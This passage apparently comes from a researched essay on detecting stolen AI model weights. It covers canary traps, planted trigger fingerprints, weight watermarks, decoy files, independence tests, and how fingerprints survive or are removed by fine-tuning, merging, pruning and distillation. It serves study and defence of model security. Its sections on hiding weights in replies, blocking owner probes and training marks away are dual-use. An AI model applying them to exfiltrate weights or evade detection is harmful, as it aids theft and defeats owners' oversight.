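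Khan's customers were building gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. A slightly unbalanced rotor can destroy itself, and centrifuges often fail without any tampering, so engineers could easily mistake a doctored part for a badly made one. The CIA was also altering goods the customers had ordered from a supplier they trusted. The Farewell operation had this advantage whenever it supplied something the Soviets had requested, while Merlin had to leave unrequested plans in a mailbox.

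Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003 and let foreign specialists remove the equipment. It did not yet have a working enrichment plant, so bad parts could have done much less damage there than in a finished plant. Iran continued and announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium. If the altered parts worked as intended, they may have delayed Iran, but they did not stop it, and a delay would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary trouble of learning to run centrifuges.

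## What must a planted flaw do to reveal a theft?

A planted flaw reveals a theft only if it turns up in the thief's own work and the owner sees it there. A detail planted to reveal copying in this way is called a tracer. Weiss's flaws did not need to be seen, because he already knew of the Soviet thefts and wanted to do damage. A chip that failed in a Soviet radar set served his purpose even if nobody in Washington ever heard about it.

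### Marks that nobody planted

The dates and places on the stolen reports helped investigators work out who had leaked them, which is the closest the Farewell case came to tracing. Oleson does not say whether the authors or the Soviet collectors had added this information. Either way, investigators saw it only because Vetrov had sent copies back to the West.

The Intel part number that Soviet engineers copied into their own microprocessor was an accidental tracer. Anyone who opened the chip could see that the design came from Intel, but not who had supplied the original.

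### A different text for each suspect

Someone who suspects a leak can make such marks on purpose, by giving each suspect a slightly different version of the same document and waiting to see which version surfaces. GCN (2021), an American publication on government technology, calls this a canary trap, a term popularized by Tom Clancy's novel *Patriot Games*. Spies also call it a barium meal test, after the drink that makes a patient's gut visible on an X-ray.

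Small changes in a few places can show which of many people leaked a text. If a text has seven places where either of two wordings would do, it has 2⁷, or 128, possible versions, enough to give each of 100 suspects a different one. If a newspaper quoted a passage containing only four of those places, an investigator could still narrow the suspects to about six. A leaker who paraphrased the text would remove differences in wording, so a careful investigator also varies a fact, such as a date or a sum of money. Two suspects who compared their copies would quickly see the differences.

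Election officials in the Canadian province of Alberta use invented voters in the same way. In 2026 a searchable database of Alberta voters appeared online, and the group behind it claimed that all the data came from public sources. According to a CBC report quoted in *Elections Alberta Investigating Provincial Elector List Published by Separatist Activists*, a court heard that each official list contains some fictitious names found on no other list, and that investigators had determined that the one online was the copy given to the Republican Party of Alberta. An invented voter is hard to explain if the data came from public sources. Investigators could use the names to identify the copy, but not the person who passed it on. Elections Alberta said in *Alleged Inappropriate Distribution of List of Electors* that nobody had breached its systems and that it believed a party with a legitimate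 copy had misused or distributed it.

An AI developer could likewise give every outside partner a differently marked copy of a model. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a watermarked copy of one of Mistral's models. He did not say whether the watermark had identified the employee.

GCN also gives a British deception of 1943 as an example of a canary trap. In that operation, intelligence officers planted false invasion plans on a corpse. GCN's label is a mistake, because the British were trying to mislead the Germans about the invasion of Sicily and had no leaker to identify. They did put a small tracer, an eyelash, inside one of the letters. It was missing when Spain returned the papers, which suggested that somebody had opened them. The false plans could mislead the Germans even if the papers never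 came back, but the British needed the letter back to check for the eyelash.

### The conditions for a tracer

*Feist v. Rural*, a dispute over telephone directories that the US Supreme Court decided in 1991, shows what a planted flaw must do to reveal copying. Rural, a Kansas telephone company, had put invented listings in its directory to detect copying. The listings existed nowhere else, so a competitor could not have found them independently. Feist, a directory publisher, took them along with the real ones. Its staff then checked Rural's listings and added street addresses, but four of the invented entries survived. Feist used the listings by printing them, so Rural could see the four entries by opening Feist's directory.

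The invented entries had proved that Feist copied, but Rural still lost. The court held that copyright did not protect an alphabetical list of names, towns and telephone numbers.

Each of these conditions is harder to meet with an AI model. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so two models built independently can share odd mistakes, which makes a shared mistake poor evidence of theft. The mark also has to be in the part the thief takes. If a developer puts it in the software that filters a model's answers, a thief who copies only the weights will leave it behind. The thief may then fine-tune the model (train it further to change its behaviour), which can weaken or remove the mark. Even a mark that survives may appear only in answers to unusual questions, which the owner must find a way to ask.

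### Why damage and detection pull apart

A damaging flaw gives the thief a reason to look for it. In the laboratory test of the Merlin plans, engineers corrected some of the planted defects without suspecting sabotage, because they wanted the device to work. If the CIA had relied on one of those defects to recognise an Iranian copy, a routine repair would have removed the evidence.

A saboteur also wants his flaw to look like bad workmanship, but a flaw meant to reveal a theft must be one that nobody would produce by accident. An erratic chip in a Soviet radar set would have been poor evidence of American origin, because Soviet factories made plenty of bad chips themselves.

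A harmless detail avoids both problems, but the owner may never see it. Suppose a stolen model gives an odd but harmless answer at random, once in 100,000 uses. If the thief's staff and customers use the model a million times a day, they will get about ten such answers daily. If the owner can ask only 1,000 questions before the thief becomes suspicious, it has about a 1 per cent chance of getting even one. The thief is therefore far more likely to notice the mark than the owner. The owner needs a mark that appears reliably when it asks a secret question and almost never otherwise.

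Weiss counted on the Soviets discovering the flaws and then distrusting even their sound goods. But a thief who finds a harmless tracer in a stolen model has less to fear from using the model. He can remove the tracer, look for others and keep using the model, and the owner loses its means of recognising the copy.

An owner could put both kinds of flaw in the same package, as the CIA apparently did with Merlin's defective plans and distinctive parts list. But the two could interfere with each other. If Iranian engineers had noticed the defects and thrown the plans away, they would not have ordered the distinctive parts. The lack of any reported orders could mean that Iran ignored the plans, changed the parts, or bought them where the CIA was not looking.

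### A rival who keeps the model to himself

A thief can profit from an AI model without showing it to anyone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that an adversary with stolen weights can replicate a model's capabilities and skip the research behind them. If a company or an intelligence agency lets only its own staff use the copy, the owner cannot send it questions, and nobody outside the organisation can monitor its use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, estimated that running a leading model of the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so the thief would not have to sell access to cover his costs.

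In such a case the owner would need an insider, as the West did before Vetrov, or would have to hope that the copy leaked again. A leak onto the internet would help a great deal, because the owner could then examine the weights directly instead of relying on the model's answers.

A rival who sells access to the stolen model takes a bigger risk, since the owner can pose as a customer. But the rival controls everything between the customer and the model. RAND recommends that developers add secret text before each user's prompt, use software to detect hostile inputs, and limit the number of queries from one account. A thief could use the same defences against the owner. The secret text might change the model's reply to the owner's test question, the detection software might block the question as abnormal, and the query limit would make it harder to try many versions. RAND considers these defences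 less reliable than most of the others it lists, so they would only partly protect the thief.

A rival would be hardest to catch if it used the stolen model only to speed up its own research. Its staff could have the model write code and plan experiments, then release a new model trained from scratch, which would contain none of the marked weights. Some marks might carry over if they trained the new model on the stolen one's answers, a process called distillation, but not if they took only an idea for a better training method from it.

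*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that access to a model's weights can also reveal some of the algorithmic innovations used to create them. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who gained sixteen months' worth of methods could reach the same performance with a quarter of the computing power. The owner would see only that a competitor had improved quickly, which can also happen without theft.

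### Catching the thief on the way out

Most of the security measures RAND lists are meant to prevent a theft or to detect one while the weights are still on the owner's machines. RAND describes 38 ways of stealing weights and five levels of protection. Its summary of the measures for each level includes tracking copies on the developer's own network, but not marking the weights so that the developer could recognise them elsewhere. RAND says planning for the harm after a theft is important but leaves it outside the study's scope.

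RAND recommends honeypots, which are decoys that only an intruder should touch. A false weights file can raise an alarm on the owner's own network as soon as somebody opens it, so the owner does not need to see the thief's product. But a decoy catches only people who touch it, and an employee who knows where the real weights are can avoid it.

The size of the file also helps the owner. In one of RAND's examples, the server holding the weights can send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, so a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to send out. RAND warns that a thief might need much less than the whole file, because compressed models still perform decently, and advises developers to leave a wide margin.

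A thief who controlled a server that answers customers could hide pieces of the model's weights in ordinary replies. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose checking whether the model could properly have produced those replies. Machines running the model correctly can give slightly different results for the same input, so the researchers first estimated how much variation was normal. Replies outside that range could be carrying hidden data. They tested the method on openly available models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. The method might catch a theft in progress, but it would not help an owner recognise a copy that had already been stolen another way.

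*Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), a survey, argues that current defences cannot completely prevent theft, and that finding copied models and going to court is more practical. That is reasonable advice against a company that sells the copied model in a country where the owner can sue, but it helps little against a foreign intelligence service that keeps the model in its own building.

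Still, an owner cannot rely on noticing the break-in. RAND writes that most intrusions by the most capable attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A tracer would give the owner another chance to learn of the theft. But AI models age quickly, so a tracer found three years later might prove the theft of an obsolete model.

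### How much does silence prove?

The value of a test depends on how often it would miss a real thief. The following four inputs are assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic:

- There is a 5 per cent chance that a particular rival has stolen the model.
- If it has, there is a 60 per cent chance that the mark survives.
- There is a 20 per cent chance that the owner can query the rival's model, whether or not the mark has survived.
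- An innocent rival produces a false alarm in 1 case in 10,000, counting mistaken tips from outsiders as well as the owner's own tests.

Of 10,000 such rivals, 500 would be thieves. The mark would survive in 300 of the stolen models, and the owner could query 60 of those. The 9,500 innocent rivals would produce about one false alarm in total.

| | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival stole the model | 60 | 440 | 500 |
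| Rival is innocent | about 1 | about 9,499 | 9,500 |

A signal would therefore raise the chance of theft from 5 per cent to about 98 per cent, since 60 of roughly 61 signals come from thieves. Finding no signal would lower it only to about 4.4 per cent, because 440 of the 9,939 cases without a signal also involve theft. If the owner managed to query the rival's model and found nothing, the chance would fall to about 2.1 per cent rather than zero, because a stolen copy might have lost its mark.

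The strength of an alarm as evidence depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If innocent rivals set off an alarm in 1 case in 100, they would produce 95 alarms, and an alarm would mean only a 39 per cent chance of theft. The value of silence as evidence depends on whether the owner can query the model and whether the mark survives. If the owner could certainly query the model and the mark survived 95 per cent of the time, silence would cut the chance of theft from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

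The starting figure of 5 per cent is a guess, not based on any record of past thefts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND cites leaks at Meta and Mistral, but leaks by people with authorised access are weak evidence of how often outsiders break in. If the true chance of theft were 0.5 per cent, a signal would still raise it to about 86 per cent. That would justify an investigation, but the owner should want more evidence before making a public accusation.

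The example is also too favorable to the owner because it treats the mark's survival and the owner's access to the rival's model as independent. A skilled thief is likely to look for marks and keep outsiders away from the model, while a careless one may do neither. Failing to detect a mark would therefore be stronger evidence against a careless theft than a skilled one. An owner without access to a rival's model learns hardly more from the test in five years than on the first day.

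Weiss later complained that the officials who dismissed his suspicions in the 1970s had forgotten that "having no evidence does not mean it is not true." They had no sources on Soviet collection, so they would probably have seen no evidence whether or not the Soviets were stealing, and the lack of it should hardly have reassured them.

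## How can a mark be planted in an AI model?

A developer can mark a model through its answers to secret questions, through patterns in the weights, through knowledge that no other model should have, or through the wording of the text it produces. The developer can also leave a false weights file where an intruder will find it. Some of these marks can be checked by posing as a customer, but checking others requires the suspect's weights file. Marks in the wording mostly reveal distillation, not stolen weights.

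### Secret questions and answers

The developer first writes a set of secret inputs, called triggers, and pairs each with an answer an ordinary model would be unlikely to give. It trains the model on these pairs along with normal data until the model gives the planted answers, then runs standard tests to check that the model's other abilities haven't suffered. If a rival's product later looks suspicious, the developer sends it the triggers and counts the planted answers.

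In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) showed how to plant a mark in models that sort images into categories. The weakness in the title is the backdoor, a security problem in which somebody trains a model to misbehave on particular inputs. The researchers collected 100 abstract images and gave each a random label, such as "automobile". During training they added two of these images to every batch of ordinary ones. The marked models gave the planted label for all 100.

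Marking the models changed their accuracy very little. On a standard test with ten categories, the unmarked model was right 93.42 per cent of the time and the marked ones 93.65 and 93.81 per cent. On a test with 100 categories, accuracy fell from 74.01 per cent without the mark to about 73.6 per cent with it. The unmarked models matched 7 per cent of the planted labels with ten categories and 1 per cent with 100, roughly what guessing would produce.

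A fraudster could also question somebody else's model, note its odd answers and claim to have planted them. To prevent this, Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a commitment in advance, which is a string of characters computed from the list of triggers and answers. The string reveals nothing about the list, and the owner cannot later find a different list that fits it. In a dispute, the owner produces the list and a judge can check it against the string. If the list becomes public, however, a thief can train his copy to answer those triggers normally.

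In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) planted triggers in 11 language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model to answer ten triggers with the Japanese word for hedgehog. The triggers were made of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random fragments of text, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". Training required only 60 examples (the ten triggers and 50 ordinary instructions) and took less than a minute on a single chip for a 13-billion-parameter model.

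The simplest version, which adjusted all the weights, severely damaged performance on standard tests. The researchers got better results by putting each trigger inside a natural-looking conversation and training the model only on the answer, not on the gibberish before it. They then fine-tuned four models marked this way on three other datasets each. Every planted answer survived in 11 of the 12 cases, and 75 per cent survived in the other. In ordinary use, the secret word appeared in only one of 8,000 sentences, 2,000 from each model.

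A thief could easily block gibberish triggers, so Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, used ordinary English sentences instead. But if the planted answer is a random word, training has to overturn what the model has learned about normal English, which harms the model's general performance.

Their solution is to choose answers that are sensible but uncommon. The software ranks the possible next words by probability, sets aside the most likely words that together make up 80 per cent of the total probability, and picks one at random from the next three. For example, a trigger about majestic mountains and serene oceans has the answer "and everything in between". Before marking, the average probability that the model would give the planted first word was 1.4 per cent.

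With this method the researchers planted 24,576 triggers in Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model, without a significant loss on standard tests. When they planted 8,192 triggers and then fine-tuned the model on other data, more than 60 per cent of the triggers survived. There is some trade-off between durability and quality. With 1,024 triggers, limiting how far training could change the model raised its average test score from 58.0 to 61.1 but cut the share of triggers that survived fine-tuning from 97 to 77 per cent. A deliberate attack is a harder test than fine-tuning. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports one that suppressed all 16 marks of this kind in a model while reducing its usefulness by less than 5 per cent.

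An owner might want thousands of triggers because each may work only once. Whoever runs the suspect model sees the question and can then block it or warn others. Having many triggers also lets the owner plant a different selection in each customer's copy. Nasery and colleagues assign triggers to copies at random. When a trigger works on a suspect model, every customer whose copy contains it gets a point, and the customer with the most points is the likely source of the leak.

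Customers who pooled their copies could spot triggers on which the copies disagreed and refuse to answer them. But some triggers would be in all their copies, and those would still work. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three customers working together, the owner almost always identified at least one of the three once there were more than 2,048 triggers in total, or about 500 in each copy.

### How strong is a match?

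Suppose an owner sends ten triggers to a suspect model and gets five planted answers. If an unrelated model would match each trigger by chance 1 per cent of the time, and the triggers are independent, the probability of exactly five matches is:

252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.000000024

The 252 is the number of ways to choose five triggers out of ten. Six or more matches add less than 1 per cent to the total, so the chance of at least five is about 2 in 100 million. Statisticians call this a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the suspect model is unrelated to the owner's. An owner who tested 1,000 unrelated models this way would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of a false alarm.

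The calculation assumes that each match is independent of the others. The ten triggers that Xu and colleagues planted all have the same answer, so one quirk in an unrelated model could produce ten matches. If one unrelated model in 10,000 answered any string of mixed Chinese and Japanese with the word for hedgehog, the chance of a false alarm would be at least 1 in 10,000, some 4,000 times higher than the formula gives. The owner can guard against this by giving each trigger a different answer, or by also testing the suspect model on similar gibberish that was never planted. A stolen copy should give the planted answer to the triggers and only rarely to the other strings, although some of the fine-tuned models in the study gave it to as many as 36 per cent of similar inputs.

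The 1 per cent figure is also an assumption. It fits random labels spread over 100 categories, but another model could be much more likely to give a particular sensible English answer than the owner's model would be without the mark. Nasery and colleagues avoid having to estimate this likelihood by picking each answer at random from three candidates and keeping the choice secret. An unrelated model then cannot match more than a third of the answers on average, however it tends to respond.

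With that cautious figure, five matches out of ten would be weak evidence, since an innocent model could produce them about 21 per cent of the time. A larger number of triggers makes up for this. If the owner plants M triggers, picks each answer from k candidates and requires m matches, the chance of a false alarm is at most:

exp[−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²]

The probability of getting 60 matches by chance from 100 triggers with three candidates each is less than one in a million. An owner with hundreds of natural-looking triggers can therefore make a strong case without knowing how other models behave, as long as the suspect model's operator allows that many queries.

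### Patterns in the weights

Some marks are patterns in a model's weights and never appear in its answers. Adi and colleagues describe earlier schemes that plant such a mark by adding a term to the error that training tries to reduce. The owner might choose a secret message of 64 ones and zeros and, for each digit, a secret way of adding up some of the weights. During training, the extra term pushes a digit's sum above zero if the digit is a one and below zero if it is a zero. To read the message, the owner repeats the sums on the weights in the suspect's file. In an unmarked model, each sum should be about equally likely to fall on either side of zero, so the chance of a complete match is 1 in 2⁶⁴, or about 1 in 18 billion billion.

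A model has billions of weights, so the owner can make such small changes without noticeably affecting its behavior. Like a list of triggers, the pattern stops being useful once the owner reveals how to read it, because a thief can then remove it.

Xu and colleagues also tested a version of their triggers that can be checked only with access to the suspect model's file. They trained the ten answers partly into the model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each piece of text, and partly into a small add-on that the owner keeps secret. To test a suspect model, the owner combines its embeddings with the rest of the original model and the secret add-on, then enters the triggers. All ten planted answers survived fine-tuning in all 11 models, and performance on standard tests barely changed. This method was more durable because fine-tuning leaves most embeddings nearly unchanged, even when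 it changes the rest of the model substantially.

These marks help only if the owner can get the file, for example because the thief publishes a modified version as his own or a court orders him to hand it over.

### Knowledge from private data

A developer can also recognise a copy by testing it for traces of the original's training data. The developer can have the original memorise a random string that appears nowhere else, then see whether the suspect model can complete it. Another method, dataset inference, doesn't require planting anything. As *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains, the developer compares how well the suspect predicts the original's training data with how well it predicts similar data that the developer held back. A copy should do noticeably better on the training data. The test works only while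 the held-back data stays secret, because a thief who obtained it could train the copy on it and remove the difference.

Private knowledge played a large part in a 2024 dispute. At the end of May, three students in the United States, two of them at Stanford University, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. The developers of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an openly available model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, said Llama3-V was their own model with the names changed and a little random noise added to the weights.

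The most striking evidence was that Llama3-V could read characters on Tsinghua's collection of bamboo strips, which are more than 2,000 years old, and made mistakes similar to MiniCPM's. The MiniCPM team had scanned and labelled the characters itself and had not published the data. Llama3-V's three creators first replied that they had used only MiniCPM's tokenizer, the component that divides text into pieces. Two of them later apologised, said they had relied on the third for the code, and withdrew the model.

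The bamboo characters were an accidental tracer, like the Intel part number in the Soviet chip. They worked well as a tracer because no public dataset could have taught a model to read them. The shared mistakes strengthened the case, because even if a rival had obtained the scans, a model he trained on them would probably have made different mistakes. But MiniCPM's weights were free to download, so the complaint was about missing credit rather than theft. Private knowledge alone would also be weaker evidence of stolen weights if the rival could have learned it by querying the owner's model many times.

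### Marks in the wording

Some developers mark the text that a model writes. The model only assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and separate software chooses one. In one common scheme, this software uses a secret key and the two preceding tokens to select a quarter of the vocabulary, then makes the tokens in that quarter more likely. The quarter changes at every step, so readers notice nothing. Anyone with the key can identify the favoured tokens in a text and count them. They make up about 25 per cent of ordinary text and a larger share of marked text.

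Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested whether a second model picks up this habit by training on marked text. They had one Llama model write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, and fine-tuned another on mixtures of marked and unmarked examples. The second model picked up the habit, but too faintly for a normal check of its writing to detect. It favoured the right tokens only after pairs of tokens it had seen in the marked text.

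The researchers therefore ran marked text through the second model and recorded which token it predicted after each pair, counting each combination only once. When 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was marked, the p-value was below 1 in 100,000. The evidence was much stronger when the owner had kept a record of what its model wrote for the suspect. If the suspect had trained on a tenth of the recorded text, the p-value fell below 10⁻³⁰.

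Tests like this need a lot of text because the effect is small. If training on marked text raised the share of favoured tokens from 25 to 26 per cent, the owner would have to score about 47,000 tokens to get a result five standard errors above chance. Sander and colleagues scored up to millions of tokens. Their most sensitive test also requires the suspect model's predicted probabilities, which an owner can get if the rival has published the model but usually not if the rival only sells access to it.

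This method will usually miss stolen weights, because the mark comes from the software that chooses the tokens and a thief will use his own. It would even miss a rival who stole the weights, ran the copy in private and trained a new model on its output, which would be unmarked. Some researchers have trained models so that the weights themselves produce marked text. That would catch more thieves, but Kuditipudi and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning often destroys the mark.

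### Decoy files

A file of weights contains only numbers, so it cannot by itself report its location to its owner after a theft. A separate program uses the numbers to turn the user's input into a result, and it connects to the internet only if it is written to do so. Some older file formats can also contain code that runs when somebody opens the file, and an owner could hide code there that reports the file's location. But a careful thief would open the file on a computer without an internet connection, or use a format that stores only numbers.

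The closest an owner could come is to train the model to request a particular web address under certain conditions, then watch for visits to that address. Many AI products already let a model search the web by writing out a request, which the surrounding software carries out. This would work only if the thief gave his copy web access and didn't notice the strange requests. The conditions would also have to never arise when honest customers use the model, or their requests would raise false alarms.

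Putting the alarm beside the file is more practical. A folder labelled as the newest model could contain a password that works only on a server the owner monitors. If somebody uses it, the owner learns that someone has been in the folder and gets a network address to investigate. But a careful intruder can disguise the address or ignore the password.

The false weights have to be convincing. A file of random numbers would be like the sandbags American officials put in the Soviet container, because the thief would discover the trick the first time he ran it. An older or smaller model would be more convincing, and the owner could fill it with triggers without worrying about its performance, since no real customer would use it. But if the owner sells access to the real model, the thief can ask both models the same difficult questions and see that his is worse.

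### Fingerprints from ordinary training

Training leaves traces that the owner can use to identify a copy without planting anything. Before training starts, the developer fills the model with random numbers. Much of a language model consists of layers containing thousands of small units, and reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the layer does. Their order is therefore arbitrary and depends on the random starting numbers. Units in the same position in two separately trained models have no particular reason to resemble each other, whereas fine-tuning a copy mostly leaves the units in their original places.

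Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used this to test whether models have a common origin. Their software pairs each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other, then checks whether paired units tend to be in the same positions. Among all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design, the test correctly identified the 69 related pairs. The p-values for those pairs were below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. The test even worked on Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 that had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

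A thief could defeat this test by shuffling the units, which would not affect the model's answers, so the researchers designed a second test. Each unit has two sets of incoming connections, and the test matches the units of the two models twice, once with each set. If the models are related, both matchings should pair the same units, even after shuffling. This test also works on models of different designs, and it showed which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1-8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Unlike the first test, it does not give exact p-values, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were distributed about as they should be.

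Both tests need the two weights files, but Kuditipudi and colleagues found a trace that an owner can detect by querying the suspect model. Language models predict data seen late in training slightly better than data seen earlier. The owner measures how well the suspect model predicts passages from the owner's training data, then checks whether it predicts the later passages better. If the owner shuffled the data before training, an unrelated model should not show this pattern.

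The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over enough passages. Five million tokens make about 78,000 passages of 64 tokens each, enough for a correlation of only 0.02 to give a p-value of about 1 in 100 million. The researchers tested 41 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models and got p-values of roughly that size or smaller for all but six. In one family, fine-tuning had made the three models with the weakest results much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a thief who escaped detection that way would have been left with a lower-quality model.

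The method also revealed an apparent mistake in the documentation of Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training. According to the documentation, the model was trained on a dataset without duplicates, but the order of the data it memorized best strongly suggests that it was trained on the version with duplicates.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from text alone, which would help an owner who could read a rival's output but not query its model. In one version of the test, the owner repeats the last part of the model's training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the suspicious text fits the original model better than the retrained versions. With small models, a few hundred tokens of text were enough. But the test stopped working after modest fine-tuning, and repeating even the end of a large training run is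 expensive.

### Pangu and Miqu

An accusation against Huawei in July 2025 shows how unplanted fingerprints can go wrong. An anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B. The group measured how widely certain weights varied in each layer of the two models and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the results. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation, saying it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

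A correlation of 0.927 is little evidence of a common origin unless we know how often unrelated models score as high. If the variation in both models grows from the first layer to the last, the two will correlate strongly even without a common origin. Raw measures of similarity can also make related models look unrelated. Xu and colleagues measured an average distance of 189 between the weights of Llama 2 and its descendant Llemma, but only 115 between those of Llama 2 and the unrelated model XGen. Zhu and colleagues correctly linked Llemma to Llama 2 with a similar distance measure by comparing the result with the distances they obtained after shuffling the units. Both Pangu and Qwen were available to download, so a test with a known rate of false alarms could have been run on them, and it would have been much better evidence than the published correlation.

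The leaked Mistral model shows a limit of unplanted fingerprints. Somebody posted it online under the name Miqu, and when Arthur Mensch acknowledged the leak, he said Mistral had trained the model from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed the connection by testing Miqu against the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The p-value was too small to represent, while two unrelated models of the same size gave 0.57 and 0.54.

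That result would have been the same for every copy Mistral had distributed, so it could not have shown which customer was responsible. Only a mark that differed from copy to copy could identify the customer. Mensch did not describe the watermark in the leaked copy. He also did not name the customer or the employee he blamed, so there was nobody to answer the accusation in public.

If the suspect model's weights are available, a planted mark adds little to the tests that Zhu and colleagues developed, unless the owner needs to know whose copy leaked. Those tests need no planted mark, so they do not reduce the model's performance, and they work on models released years ago. The training-order test requires the owner to have kept a record of the order of the training data, but it remains useful even if the owner explains the method publicly.

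Planted triggers have a bigger advantage when the owner can only ask the suspect model questions. Ten triggers of 16 tokens each come to 160 tokens, while the training-order test used between 100,000 and 5 million. Even 5 million tokens would cost only $25 at RAND's upper estimate of half a cent per thousand. But the suspect's operator might notice a customer who sent tens of thousands of unrelated passages and asked for the probability of every word. Some services don't provide those probabilities, so the owner would have to estimate them from the model's replies. An owner who expects to be able to ask only a few questions before the operator becomes suspicious still has good reason to plant triggers before the model leaves its control.

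## Would a mark survive a thief who looks for it?

A trigger helps the owner only if it still works when the owner queries the stolen copy. A thief may damage it by accident while adapting the model. A thief who expects a mark can try to find it, block it or train it away, and in published experiments these attempts have usually succeeded.

### A thief who isn't looking

Fine-tuning is the most likely way for a thief to damage a mark by accident. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, planted three kinds of trigger in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on a public set of instructions and answers, and every trigger still worked. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports almost equally good results for most of its models after training on general instructions and on medical conversations.

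*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested whether marks survive fine-tuning on French chatbot conversations. Afterwards, one older kind of trigger worked 40 per cent of the time in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and never in two smaller models. Another older kind failed in all three. The paper's own mark survived every time. With this mark, the model learns to favour certain secret words when it writes about a chosen subject, such as health, rather than to give fixed answers.

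The training data probably explain much of the difference, since training a model to converse in another language is likely to change it more than training it on English instructions. Researchers who propose a new mark also have a reason to pick tests that older marks fail. An owner can't choose what data the thief will use, so the lower figures are a safer guide.

An operator can also hide a mark without changing the weights. The same researchers put a system prompt, or standing instruction, before each question, and one trigger stopped working in the two larger models. Fine-tuning had erased that same trigger from all three models.

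A thief short of computing power may compress the model. One way is quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. The marks in *Prompt2Fingerprint* still worked after quantization, probably because a well-trained trigger makes its answer far more likely than any other, and slightly rounding the weights rarely changes which answer is most likely.

Pruning, which deletes the less useful weights, does more damage. *Echoes of ownership* (2026) tested marks in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, after fine-tuning three copies and then deleting 10, 20 or 30 per cent of their weights. Pruning made the marks less reliable, though they held up better than those from the competing schemes.

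Pruning also affects fingerprints that nobody planted. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), one method that compares weights directly measured almost no similarity between a model and its pruned copies, and another never scored above 0.58, where 1 means identical. *AttnDiff* (2026) instead compares the models' attention, which determines how much each part of the input influences the next word. Its scores for pruned copies never fell below 0.9879. But as with the accusation against Huawei's Pangu, a high score is good evidence only if unrelated models score much lower.

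Some weight-based fingerprints are very hard to remove by fine-tuning. *SELF* (2025) reports that one in Llama 2-7B was still recognisable after training that had badly damaged the model.

Thieves might also merge the stolen model with another of the same design by averaging their weights. Fu and colleagues mixed marked models with clean ones in proportions between 40:60 and 60:40. An equal mix removed every mark of one kind from Qwen2.5-7B, but all of them survived at other ratios. A planted answer can vanish this suddenly because the owner sees it only if it remains the model's most likely answer. Merging can hide it by lowering its probability just below that of an ordinary answer.

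Triggers are least likely to survive distillation. The new model is trained on the stolen one's answers to everyday questions, not the secret ones, so its training doesn't teach it the secret replies. *Watermark Basins* (2026) cites earlier research that similarly argued that planted marks don't always carry over because they don't resemble normal data.

Marks in the wording can do much better. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes one for mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many groups of weights, called experts. Certain experts learn to favour a secret set of tokens. Because the mark is in the weights, a thief who copies them also copies the mark.

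To check this, the researchers had two marked models, OLMoE and a DeepSeek model, continue 40,000 passages each, producing about 20 million tokens. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each set. The test flagged 79 per cent of the texts written by one new model and 81 per cent of those by the other, compared with about 1.4 per cent of the texts from control models that had learned from unmarked versions.

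At those rates, a model with the mark would have a better than 99 per cent chance of producing at least five flagged texts out of ten. A model without the mark would do so about once in 8 million tries, if the texts are independent. The second figure is less certain because the rate for unmarked models comes from only two controls. A thief could also weaken the mark by mixing in other training data. Still, this kind of mark could expose a rival who runs the stolen weights in private and sells only a new model trained on their output, as long as the owner can get samples of the new model's text.

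A developer worried about customers distilling its model through normal access could also use the method in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026), in which a second model predicts which word choices would leave the most detectable trace in a student model. Xu and Robey report stronger detection than earlier methods for the same loss of quality in mathematics, dialogue and programming. Like most marks in a model's wording, this one is not in the weights.

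### A thief who expects a mark

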